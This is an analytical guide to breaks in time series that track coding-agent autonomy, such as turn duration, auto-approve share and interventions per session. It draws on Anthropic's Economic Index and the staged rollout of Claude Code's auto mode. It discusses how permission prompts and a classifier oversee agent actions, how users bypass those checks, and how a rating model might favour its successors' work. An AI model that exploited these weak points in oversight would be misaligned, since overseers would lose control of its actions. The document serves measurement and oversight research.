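# Breaks in AI agent autonomy trends caused by product and model changes

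## Define the series and decide what counts as a break

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. Some users approve every command before the agent runs it, while others assign a task and check the result later. The companies that make coding agents, and some outside researchers, track how independently the agents work, for example by measuring how long one runs before a human steps in. An autonomy series is one such measure recorded repeatedly over time for a single product.

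These series sometimes jump from one week to the next because a vendor changes what its software logs, switches a default setting, raises a usage limit or replaces the model. A break is a date after which you can't compare a series' values with earlier ones without adjusting or explaining them.

Official statisticians face this problem with household and business surveys. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020) write in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* that comparability over time is a key requirement of such surveys, and often a reason to leave them unchanged for as long as possible. Because redesigns still happen, they consider it important to quantify the discontinuity. A coding agent is even less likely to stay the same, since its maker may change it from one week to the next.

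### What the common measures count

Most of the public figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn begins with a user's message, includes everything Claude does in response, and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A session is a group of turns that the analyst counts together under a stated rule, such as all turns between opening and closing the program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions. A typical session has about four turns, and Claude takes around ten actions per user message on average. The study leaves out runs that involve no back-and-forth with a user, although Anthropic calls them a substantial share of activity.

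Within a turn, the agent may have to show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The permission mode determines which actions need a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode needs the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Auto mode hands that review to another model, called the classifier. An intermediate mode, acceptEdits, allows file edits and some common file commands without a prompt but still requires one for most other commands.

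Turn duration is the most quoted measure. Analysts report its median and a high percentile, usually the 99.9th, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median of around 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile that had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log in public, and found a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes for the same product. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software-analytics vendor Jellyfish (jellyfishresearch), gives corresponding figures of 1 minute and 94 minutes for what it labels sessions.

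Different users explain some of that spread, and how duration is measured probably explains more. Jellyfish's formula subtracts the first minute from the last, adds one, and includes idle gaps, so a median of 1 minute is the lowest value the method can return. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's telemetry records the time a tool call spends waiting for a permission decision separately from the time it spends executing. A maintainer who includes the waiting time will count time spent waiting for the user as autonomous work.

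The auto-approve share is the share of sessions in which the agent acts without manual approval of each action. In Anthropic's February study, it was roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with 750. A precise definition has to specify whether to count acceptEdits sessions and sessions that start in Manual mode but switch to auto mode halfway, which takes a few keystrokes. The share also measures a setting rather than how much attention users pay. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the human's approvals are pro forma, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its configuration suggests.

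Interruptions per turn can rise together with the auto-approve share, so an increase does not necessarily mean less autonomy. Anthropic found that new users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Its explanation is that people who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, whereas people who let the agent run interrupt when something goes wrong. The rate also depends on what counts as an interruption. Baumann and colleagues found hard interruptions in 4.5% of Claude Code turns, but the figure came to about half when they added corrections, rejections and failure reports that users typed after the agent had stopped.

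Human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a company case study, measures interventions per request instead. It counts each time a human must steer, correct or guide the workflow, and reports an average of 2.9 and a median of 2. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts interventions only on tasks that the agent completed successfully, so an agent that starts to fail more often can show a lower total because the interventions on its failed tasks are left out. The paper also measures the proportion of all tasks completed with at most *k* interventions each, which avoids this problem.

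### Model, user and product move the same number

Anthropic concludes in its February study that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy it observed, so none of these measures depends on the model alone. The model affects autonomy by stopping to ask when it is unsure, and users affect it by trusting the model with more or by changing how they watch it. Product design also matters. Anthropic acknowledges that it may explain part of what the study observed, because Claude Code's default settings at the time required manual approval, which pushed new users towards approving each action.

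Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A vendor that makes auto mode the starting mode, as Anthropic has since done, moves many users some way from approver towards observer on the day of the release. The auto-approve share rises even if the model is unchanged and users trust it no more than before.

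Other series can move on the same day. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so turns may get longer and questions rarer. Even in quiet periods, several things affect turn duration. Faster models and subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) shorten turns, while users who attempt bigger tasks lengthen them. Anthropic says it cannot measure these influences separately and observes only their net result.

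### Behaviour, measurement and noise

It helps to write the recorded value for week *t* as a sum:

*y*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *b* is the underlying behaviour, the value a perfect instrument would measure across every session. The measurement effect, *m*, is whatever logging, sampling and classification add to or subtract from that value, and *e* is noise.

A measurement break is a break in *m*, in which the recorded value changes although what agents and users do has not. A behaviour shift is a break in *b*, in which a product or model change alters what agents or users do. Suppose, with invented figures, that users auto-approve in 40% of sessions and the logger misses a tenth of those, so the series shows 36%. If an engineer repairs the logger, the series rises to 40%. It would also rise to 40% if the logger stayed broken and the behaviour rose to a little over 44%.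 The series records only the sum of *b* and *m*, so it can't distinguish the two cases on its own. That takes outside information, such as a change record (a dated list of every change that could affect the series) or an overlap period in which both versions of the instrument measured the same thing.

The plain sum is a simplification because measurement effects often scale with the quantity they distort. The faulty logger in the example subtracts 4 points when the true share is 40%, but it would subtract 6 points if the true share were 60%. A correction that works for one year may therefore be wrong for the next.

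Changes in who uses the product don't fit neatly into either kind of break. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. Suppose a product's experienced users auto-approve in 40% of sessions and its new users in 20%, with sessions split evenly between the two groups. The overall share is 30%. If the number of sessions then doubles and all the additional ones come from new users, the share falls to 25%, even though no one has changed their habits. The fall is real and belongs in *b*, because a smaller part of the product's work now runs without manual approval. But no product or model change caused it, and calling it a behaviour shift would mislead. It is sensible to enter the growth in the change record and publish figures for the two groups separately.

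When the sample changes but the user base doesn't, the effect belongs in *m*. In practice, both tend to change together. Between the April and September 2026 releases of the SWE-chat data, the number of code repositories rose from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The share of agent-written code that ended up in users' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The later release also covers several more months of use, so the 15-point increase is partly due to the changed sample and perhaps partly due to progress. The two totals aren't enough to separate these effects.

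### The shapes a break takes

People expect a break to look like a step, where the level jumps at one date and stays there. A new default or counting rule typically produces this shape. The size of a step is the sudden change in level minus any change due to the existing trend. Subtracting the trend is important when the series was already climbing.

In a change of slope, the series continues through the date without a jump, then climbs faster or slower than before. A feature that people discover gradually, such as a new option in the permission prompt to switch the session to auto mode, would likely cause this kind of break. Analysts can easily miss it in the first weeks and later mistake it for growing trust.

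A pulse is a temporary rise. In Jellyfish's data on its customers' Claude Code use, the 99.9th-percentile turn under the model Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April, within its predecessor's range of 70 to 100 minutes. An analyst who treated the spike as a step would have reported a large lasting gain when there was little or none. The spike itself may also be unreliable, because few people use a new model soon after its release, and with a thousand turns in a day the 99.9th percentile depends on the longest one or two.

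Finally, a break can change the tail or spread of a distribution without moving its median or average. In an invented example, a vendor starts cutting off every turn at 30 minutes, so a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes drops to 30 while the median stays the same. In another, half of a product's users go from auto-approving 30% of their sessions to 10%, the other half go from 30% to 50%, and the average stays at 30%. Baumann and colleagues saw a mild case in real data, where the median turn length stayed relatively stable over a period of months while the tail fluctuated. A maintainer who keeps only one summary figure per week will miss at least one of these breaks.

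### The question decides what happens to a step

In this example, which uses invented figures, a product's auto-approve share rises from 30% in week 1 to 34% by week 9. In week 10 the vendor makes auto mode the default, and the share is 62%. By week 16 it reaches 65%.

| Period (invented data) | Auto-approve share | Change in points | Points per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 to week 9 | 30% to 34% | 4 | 0.5 |
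| Week 9 to week 10 | 34% to 62% | 28 | 28 |
| Week 10 to week 16 | 62% to 65% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Week 1 to week 16 | 30% to 65% | 35 | 2.3 |

Of the 35 points, 7 came within the two segments and 28 between weeks 9 and 10. The share had been gaining half a point a week, so about half a point of the 28 would presumably have come without any new default, which leaves a step of 27.5. The average of 2.3 points a week in the last row is calculated correctly, but it doesn't match the change in any week of the series.

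Whether to remove the step depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know how much work runs unsupervised, perhaps because they worry about errors that no human catches, should keep it. Sessions in which a person used to approve each action now run without that approval, and the risk is the same even though a default caused the change. For that reader, 65% is the right figure for week 16, and removing the step would understate the exposure by almost half.

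Anyone asking whether users trust the agent more has to separate out the step, because most of those 28 points come from people who did nothing. The other 7 points, from within the segments, are also hard to interpret because the new default changed what the measure picks up. Up to week 9, a session ran in auto mode only if the user had switched approval off, which is some evidence of trust. From week 10, a session runs in auto mode unless the user switches approval back on, so it may reflect trust, indifference or not having noticed the change. The slope is half a point a week both before and after the break, but it may not mean the same thing in each segment.

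Suppose instead that the default never changed, and that in week 10 an engineer began counting acceptEdits sessions as auto-approved. The curve would look the same, but the step would be a measurement break, and it would have to be removed from the series whatever question the reader is asking.

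## Check for changes in logging, sampling and classification

Measurement breaks have to be removed from the series anyway, so it makes sense to look for them before attributing a jump to users or agents. Producing a published figure takes five steps. The software records events, a script groups them into sessions, an analyst draws a sample, a model labels each item in it, and another script turns the labels into a percentage. A change at any step can move the figure even when the product looks the same to its users.

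Most of the real cases below come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of what people use Claude for and how much of each task they hand over to it. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) started it with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, and Anthropic has changed the method several times since. The Index mainly covers chat rather than coding agents, but its trends show the same kinds of breaks.

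### Recorded events

An agent's log consists of events such as tool calls, permission prompts and user messages. A new version of the software may add an event type, drop one or change what triggers an event. Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls per turn and its subagents make another 10, which the software doesn't log. When a release starts logging them, the logged actions per turn double to 20, even though the work is the same.

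Missing events particularly distort the auto-approve share, because a session whose prompts weren't recorded looks the same as one that needed none. If 600 of 1,000 sessions contain at least one permission prompt, the share is 40%. A bug that loses the prompts from 30 of those 600 would raise it to 43%. Counting the permission mode that the software records for each session is safer than inferring it from the absence of prompts.

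The recorded duration of a turn also depends on whether the script counts the time that tool calls spend waiting for permission. For example, if a call waits 6 minutes for the user and then runs for 2, a script that counts the wait adds 8 minutes to the turn, while one that leaves it out adds 2. Switching from the first script to the second would shorten the recorded duration of every turn in which the user was slow to answer.

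Vendors announce some of these changes in their changelogs and monitoring documentation. But they write changelogs for the product's users, and a line about telemetry can appear among dozens of bug fixes. It's worth searching each release for the names of the events and fields that the series depends on, and treating a fix to an existing counter as seriously as a new counter. Customers who use a vendor's precomputed metrics, as GitHub Copilot customers can, depend even more on its notices because they usually can't recompute the old figure from raw events.

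A changelog gives the date of the release, but users update over days or weeks. A logging change in the software on their machines therefore spreads gradually and can look like a change of slope. If the log includes the version number, plotting each version separately shows the sudden jump between versions. A change on the vendor's servers tends to affect every version on the same day. These patterns help locate the change but don't prove that logging caused the break, because the release that changed the logging may also have changed the interface.

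### Session cutoffs

Many logs have no clear end to a session, because users leave the program open and come back later. Analysts therefore often start a new session after a fixed period without activity, called the idle cutoff. The length of this cutoff affects every figure that has sessions in the denominator.

Suppose a product's users complete 1,000 work episodes in a week and step in 3,600 times. In 200 of the episodes, the user takes one 45-minute break.

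| Idle cutoff (invented data) | Sessions | Interventions | Interventions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 3,600 | 3.6 |
| 30 minutes | 1,200 | 3,600 | 3.0 |

The shorter cutoff splits each of the 200 interrupted episodes in two. Interventions per session fall by a sixth, which looks like growing autonomy, although people supervise the agent as before. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell much further, from 5.4 to 3.3. Splitting alone would cause that drop only if it produced about 64% more sessions from the same work, so a change of cutoff could explain part of a drop like that but hardly all of it.

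The auto-approve share can change too, if people take breaks more often in one kind of session. Suppose users auto-approve in 400 of the 1,000 episodes, and 150 of the 200 interrupted episodes are auto-approved. Under the 30-minute cutoff, 550 of 1,200 sessions are auto-approved, so the share rises from 40% to 46%. Turn duration doesn't change, since the cutoff only regroups turns.

For agents, session boundaries also depend on which events reset the inactivity timer. If only user messages reset it, a 30-minute cutoff splits a session whenever the agent works alone for 45 minutes and the user then replies. An autonomy series is meant to capture these long runs, and the error grows as agents take on longer tasks and more sessions are split. Resetting the timer after any event, from the agent or the user, avoids this.

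A maintainer who keeps the raw events can measure the difference by applying both cutoffs to the same weeks. Reporting interventions per 100 turns alongside the session figure also helps, because the cutoff doesn't affect the number of turns.

The Index also covers Anthropic's API, through which other software calls Claude, but this data can't be grouped into sessions. API requests arrive with nothing linking them to earlier exchanges, according to Anthropic's January report, *Economic primitives* (2026). Each record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), adds that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks.

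By February 2026, automation in the API sample had fallen sharply, even though Claude Code, a coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sample. One possible reason is that a call from the middle of an agent's run, seen on its own, doesn't look like someone handing over a complete task. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, and firms may have changed how they use the API. But the typical record was now of a different kind, so the automated share of API traffic shouldn't be read as a trend until someone separates Claude Code's calls from the rest.

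### Samples

Until March 2026, each Index report drew on about seven days of conversations. One report covered November 13 to 20, 2025, and the next covered February 5 to 12, 2026. Between them, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the drop in coursework to students being on winter break, and says a rise in signups brought more casual users.

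The new users are a real change in who uses the product and the holiday only reflects the choice of week, but either can move an autonomy figure. For example, if users hand over the whole task in 60% of coursework conversations and 40% of personal ones, a shift of 7% of all conversations from coursework to personal use lowers the overall share by 1.4 points. A maintainer who has to work with short windows can compare the same weeks of each year, or weight every sample to a fixed mix of uses.

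The plans covered by a sample can also change. Handa and colleagues sampled conversations from the Free and Pro plans, and the November 2025 sample also included the Max plan. If Max customers delegate more than others, including them raises average delegation.

Work also moves from one product to another. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, which Anthropic describes as coding work migrating between the two. If the users who moved were the ones who delegated most, autonomy on Claude.ai would fall even if autonomy across Anthropic's products rose. The Claude.ai series would still be accurate for that product, but it couldn't support a claim about how people use Claude in general.

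### Labels assigned by a model

Nobody can read a million conversations, so a model labels them. A classifier that sorts sessions into autonomous and not autonomous makes two kinds of error, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly autonomous sessions that the classifier labels as autonomous. Specificity is the proportion of the other sessions that it correctly labels as not autonomous. If *p* is the true share, the reported share *r* is:

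*r* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the autonomous sessions that the classifier catches, and the second counts the sessions that it wrongly adds.

In an invented example, the true share is 40%. The old classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. It correctly flags 34 of the 40 points and wrongly flags 6 of the other 60, so it reports 40%. A new classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and the same specificity. It correctly flags 38 points, wrongly flags the same 6 and reports 44%. The series rises by 4 points at the switch although the product has not changed. The new classifier makes fewer errors, but its estimate is less accurate because the old classifier's misses and false positives cancelled out.

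Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new classifier, this is (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 40%. Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease rates for diagnostic test errors.

Subtracting a fixed 4 points from every figure after the switch would not correct the error because, like the faulty logger's, it changes with the true share. When the true share is 60%, the old classifier reports 55% and the new one 61%, a gap of 6 points. A 20-point rise in the true share appears as 15 points with the old classifier and 17 with the new one. A change of classifier can therefore look like both a step and a change of slope.

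The main difficulty with the formula is that someone has to measure sensitivity and specificity against human labels. If human raters check 200 autonomous and 200 other sessions for the new classifier in the example, sampling error in those checks alone gives the corrected 40% a margin of about 3 points either way, nearly as large as the step the formula was supposed to remove. Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of sessions. A classifier that does well on short requests may do worse on long agent runs, so last year's measurements may not hold this year.

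Human raters may also disagree about where delegation begins, in which case the "true" share is only the share they would have assigned. Anthropic acknowledged these limits when it introduced new classifiers in January 2026, including one that rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. A human researcher checked the chat versions on a small set of transcripts, and Anthropic claims only directional accuracy for them. That is enough to conclude that building a website leaves more decisions to Claude than translating a letter, but not to interpret a change of a few points over time.

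The wording of the classifier's prompt also matters. For the autonomy rating, Anthropic found that asking the model to reason before answering substantially improved its performance. A maintainer should therefore record the full prompt and the exact model version, and note any change to either in the change record.

### Aggregation

Even after every conversation has been labeled, a trend can be distorted by a change in which conversations count toward the total. Handa and colleagues reported that 43% of conversations were automated and 57% augmented, meaning that the user worked through the task together with Claude. Anthropic later reported 41% and 56% for data it dates to January 2025, leaving about 3% that matched no category. Dividing 41 by the remaining 97 gives a little over 42%, and rounding can account for the rest, so the first paper probably excluded the unmatched conversations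 from its total. Comparing its 43% with the 49% published for August 2025 gives a rise in automation of 6 percentage points, while starting from the later figure of 41% gives 8.

Minimum counts can cause a much larger jump. To protect privacy, Anthropic only analyses tasks that appear in at least 15 conversations. That is 0.015% of a sample of 100,000 conversations but only 0.0015% of a sample of a million, so the larger sample includes many rarer tasks. When Anthropic repeated an estimate of AI's effect on US productivity growth with a sample ten times larger, including every task above the old minimum would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to roughly 5 percentage points a year.

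Anthropic called that increase mechanical and chose a new minimum of 0.02% because it reproduced the earlier result. This keeps the estimate continuous, but it means the agreement between the two samples is not evidence for the 1.8. An autonomy series that averages over tasks or customers above some minimum count has the same problem whenever its sample grows.

Outside analysts can also introduce breaks when they process the data. *Access the 'Anthropic Economic Index' Dataset* (Coverdale, 2026) is the manual for a software package that downloads the Index data. Files up to March 2025 have one row per task or occupation, while later files have one for each combination of place, category and measure. The package can't compare the two formats directly, so users have to write their own code to match them. It also finds the latest file by sorting file names, and Coverdale warns that this may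 pick the wrong file if Anthropic changes its naming system.

### The automated share of Claude.ai conversations

The best-documented break in the Index is in this share. The classifier sorts conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automated. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user passes results such as error messages back to Claude until the task is done. The other three patterns count as augmented: refining a draft together, learning about a topic, and asking Claude to check one's own work.

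The share shows how often people hand over a task, though it isn't a pure measure of autonomy. Anthropic points out that a request to translate a paragraph is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

| Sample | Model that assigned the labels | Automated | Augmented | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | An earlier Claude model | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
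| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that, in the August figures, automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. They suggested that better models needed fewer corrections or that users had grown more confident about delegating, and said a changing user base might also play a part.

According to a note at the end of the chapter, Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used for the previous report, and the automated share came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive conversations still rose significantly across a wide range of occupations, which is good evidence that people did delegate more. But if the model that produced the January labels classified conversations roughly as Sonnet 3.7 does, about half of the 8-point rise came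 from the change of classifier.

The claim that automation had overtaken augmentation fails this check. With 45% of conversations automated, augmentation's share could be lower only if more than 10% fitted neither category, and in the published August data 3.9% did.

By November the automated share was back at 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features, namely file creation, persistent memory and Skills (which let users customise workflows), may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It noted that the share was still above its level at the start of the year, and concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation but that the August spike had "overstated how quickly it was materializing".

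These are reasonable suggestions, but the classifier had changed again. The January 2026 report states in a footnote that Sonnet 4.5 assigned the November labels and that the effects of such changes "tend to be modest". Anthropic had quantified only one such effect, and it was 4 points, the same size as the fall from August to November. If the Sonnet 3.7 figure for August replaces the published one, the series becomes 41%, 45%, 45%, with no spike. That series also mixes classifiers, so it doesn't prove that the spike was an artefact, but it does show that the change of classifier alone could have produced one.

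Anthropic also observed that the shift back appeared across many kinds of work, which counts against a change in the mix of tasks as the cause. A change in the classifier could still explain the shift, because a model that places the boundary between categories slightly differently would do so for all kinds of work.

There is a similar doubt about the directive figures. The directive share fell by 7 points while the automated share fell by 4, so the feedback loop share must have grown by about 3, after shrinking by about 4 between January and August. Users may have changed their habits twice, or successive models may have differed in whether they labeled conversations with a few follow-up messages as directive or as feedback loops.

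Anthropic could largely settle the question by labelling the November sample with Sonnet 4, or the August sample with Sonnet 4.5. It ran that kind of check for August, but the January 2026 report mentions none for November. Until Anthropic publishes one, the size of the November fall remains unknown. The rerun by Appel and colleagues is, until then, better evidence of growing delegation than any comparison between the published totals.

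Anthropic describes the February 2026 change in words, as a slight increase in augmentation due to small rises in learning and in users asking Claude to check their work. The automated share was therefore at or a little below 45%. The same sample includes the winter break and the influx of casual users, so a small change means very little.

Readers can now easily miss these changes. Anthropic has released a connector that lets people query the Index data from within Claude, and one of its suggested questions is how the tasks people automate have changed over the past year. An answer that compares only the published totals would present each change of classifier as a change in behaviour.

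### The June 2026 pipeline

With the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the seven-day windows with continuous sampling, which samples conversations every day, and began publishing monthly figures. It also combined chat with Cowork, a product for longer agentic tasks, under the heading "Claude conversations", but kept the API separate.

The move from week-long to month-long samples probably has little effect on the measured share of personal use. Personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a sample with a higher proportion of weekend days would show more of it. April 2026 had 8 weekend days out of 30, and May had 10 out of 31. If every day had the same number of conversations, that difference would change the personal share by less than a percentage point. The proportion of weekend days in a full week falls between those of the two months,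 so switching from a week to either month would change the share by even less.

Unusual days are a bigger concern. Tax-related conversations in the United States were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample that included the filing deadline would have given that day about four times the weight it has in a monthly figure. Monthly figures are therefore steadier, and some of the fluctuations in the older reports may have come from the choice of week.

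Combining chat with Cowork is the more serious break. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of chat conversations and 75% of Cowork conversations are automated. If Cowork makes up a tenth of the combined total, the automated share jumps from 45% to 48% on the day the two are merged, which is a measurement break. If Cowork then grows to a fifth of the total, the share rises to 51%. This second rise is real, because more of the work now happens in a product where people delegate more.

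Anthropic's own data show that autonomy can differ by product, with Claude scoring 0.37 points higher on the 1-to-5 scale in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of output, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. The gap is still 0.26 points when only Sonnet conversations are compared, so the choice of model doesn't explain all of it. Correcting the series would require the difference between Cowork and chat, which these figures don't give.

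April and May 2026 can be compared with each other if the same classifier labelled both months, though Cowork's share may have grown. The merger doesn't affect comparisons of API figures from before and after the change, but the sampling is different and the problem with Claude Code's small calls remains. The automated share of the new combined group can't be treated as a continuation of the older automated share of Claude.ai conversations. The main text of the June report doesn't treat it as one, and uses the automated share mainly to compare groups of survey respondents.

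Anthropic could fairly easily make its newer data comparable with an earlier report's. The newer data are continuous, so it could take seven days of chat conversations, leave out Cowork, and label them with the earlier report's classifier. This would be a form of dual logging, in which the old and new instruments measure the same conversations. Outsiders can't do this with monthly totals that combine chat and Cowork.

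### When a model rates its own successors

The classifier problem is more awkward in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, which uses Anthropic's own models to rate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The company will presumably want to replace the rating model as better ones arrive, so anyone comparing two months needs to know which model rated each month and whether Anthropic re-rated earlier months after a change.

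In an invented example, the old rating model judges that Claude led 10% of the work in June, and a new one puts July's share at 15%. If the new model would have given June 14%, the real increase is 1 point, not 5. Rating the earlier data again with the new model removes the false jump, but it also revises figures that people have already quoted, so the old values should stay available next to the new ones.

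Even a series that uses a single model throughout may drift if that model gives higher ratings to work that resembles its own. A fixed set of past projects with human ratings would help. Each new model could rate the set before it takes over, and Anthropic could publish the difference. Outsiders can't run that test because they don't have the records. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

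## Check for changes in defaults, interface and usage limits

If logging, sampling and classification have stayed the same, the next thing to check is the product. A new default, a redesigned prompt or a higher usage limit usually changes behaviour, so the jump in the series is real. The jump can still mislead, because the same release may change which users a measure covers or how the software divides the agent's work into turns. Claude Code's move to auto mode in 2026 had several of these effects, and Anthropic has published enough dates to follow the move closely.

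### How auto mode became the default

Claude Code sessions used to start in Manual mode unless the user chose another mode. Anthropic released auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users had to enable it with a command-line option and then select it, so early auto mode sessions came from people who had deliberately chosen it. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in the week of May 18, according to Anthropic's weekly release notes (2026).

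The default changed later, in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, gave August 14 as the start date for three plans. The September dates below come from Anthropic's changelog (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Research preview | Team |
| May 18–22 | Auto mode available | Pro |
| July 10 | General availability | All users |
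| August 7 | No more charge for the classifier | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team |
| August 14 | Auto mode is the default for new sessions | Pro, Max and Team |
| September 19 | No more charge for the classifier in most sessions | Enterprise, API and cloud providers |
| September 25 | Auto mode is the default for interactive sessions | Cloud providers, and users with telemetry off |
| September 28 | Auto mode is the default in the terminal and VS Code | Every plan and provider |

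In August, Anthropic planned to extend the default to the remaining plans "in the coming month". The extension took about seven weeks, so a maintainer who entered the planned date in the change record would have misplaced the break. On October 22, Anthropic added a notice that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. If those apps include Cowork, the Economic Index's combined figures for chat and Cowork may have a break around the end of October.

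Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier a week before the default changed on the first three plans. *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that classifier calls stopped counting toward usage limits, and it includes instructions for turning on auto mode before the switch. Some users probably turned it on early, so comparing the week of August 7 to 13 with the week after would understate the jump. The weeks before August 7 are a safer baseline.

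Ishikawa (2026), in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*, reports that the July 10 release opened auto mode on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI and made Opus 4.8 the default model on both. Customers who reach Claude through these cloud providers could already use auto mode, but Anthropic had required them to set an environment variable first. If their turns got longer after July 10, we can't tell from the date alone whether the permission mode or the model was responsible.

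Some users saw no change in August. Anthropic kept any default that a Team administrator had set for the organisation, and any that users had set for themselves unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions also start in Manual mode in organisations that use its HIPAA configuration for health data, and when the user has picked an older model that auto mode doesn't support. The new default requires a recent version of Claude Code, with a later minimum version on Windows than on macOS or Linux. The change will therefore appear more gradually in the data than if everyone had switched on one date.

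The default changed differently for scripted runs, in which Claude Code works with nobody at the keyboard. On September 29 Anthropic made auto mode the default for scripted runs on cloud providers or with telemetry off, and on October 16 it changed them back to Manual mode. A series that includes these runs could show a pulse lasting two and a half weeks. Manual mode also works differently in scripted runs, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it. It makes sense to leave scripted runs out of the auto-approve share or to report them separately.

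Anthropic's announcement contains no usage figures from after August 14, even though the company updated the page in October, so outsiders can't use it to work out the size of the step. Someone with access to the data could use Enterprise customers as a comparison group, because their default changed six weeks later.

### What users were already doing

Many users had stopped approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have reached 56% to 60% by August 14 even if the default had not changed.

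Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, a mode that skips nearly all permission checks and has no classifier.

Because of these habits, a jump in the auto-approve share can overstate the drop in approval prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 sessions run without manual approval and 70 start in Manual mode. In half of the 70, the user has a rule that allows nearly any shell command. The new default then moves 60 of the 70 to auto mode, 30 from each half. The auto-approve share rises from 30% to 90%, but in 30 of the 60 sessions that moved, the user was hardly approving any shell commands before the change and mainly loses the prompts for file edits.

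For those 30 sessions, the new default even adds a check. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow-rules so that the classifier can review the commands those rules used to let through. Narrower rules still apply, and Claude Code doesn't change the settings file. A maintainer who counts rules in settings files will see no drop on August 14, but growth will probably slow, because people write allow-rules when they are tired of prompts, and they see few prompts in auto mode. Slower growth from mid-August wouldn't show that users had become more cautious.

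Moving a session from bypassPermissions to auto mode doesn't change the auto-approve share, because both modes count toward it. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Since mid-May, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, but the auto-approve share would not reflect that change.

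Product changes can also move sessions away from auto-approval. Since September 1, Claude Code has ignored bypassPermissions in a project's own settings files. According to Anthropic's documentation, such sessions start in Manual mode. That would slightly lower the auto-approve share among teams that had stored the setting with their code. Publishing separate figures for Manual, auto and bypassPermissions would show all these shifts.

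Two smaller interface changes also affected how many people left Manual mode. The option to switch to auto mode from a shell command's prompt became available on August 26, so any change in slope it caused among people who had stayed in Manual mode should begin around then. On August 28, Anthropic fixed the timing of its offer to make auto mode the default. Before the fix, the offer could appear while someone was typing, and pressing Enter to send a message could answer the offer instead, so some of the earlier acceptances may have been accidental.

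### Approval rates after the prompts disappear

A change of default can also make a familiar measure misleading. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code before the default changed. After such a change, the approval rate can fall even if users have not become less trusting or more cautious.

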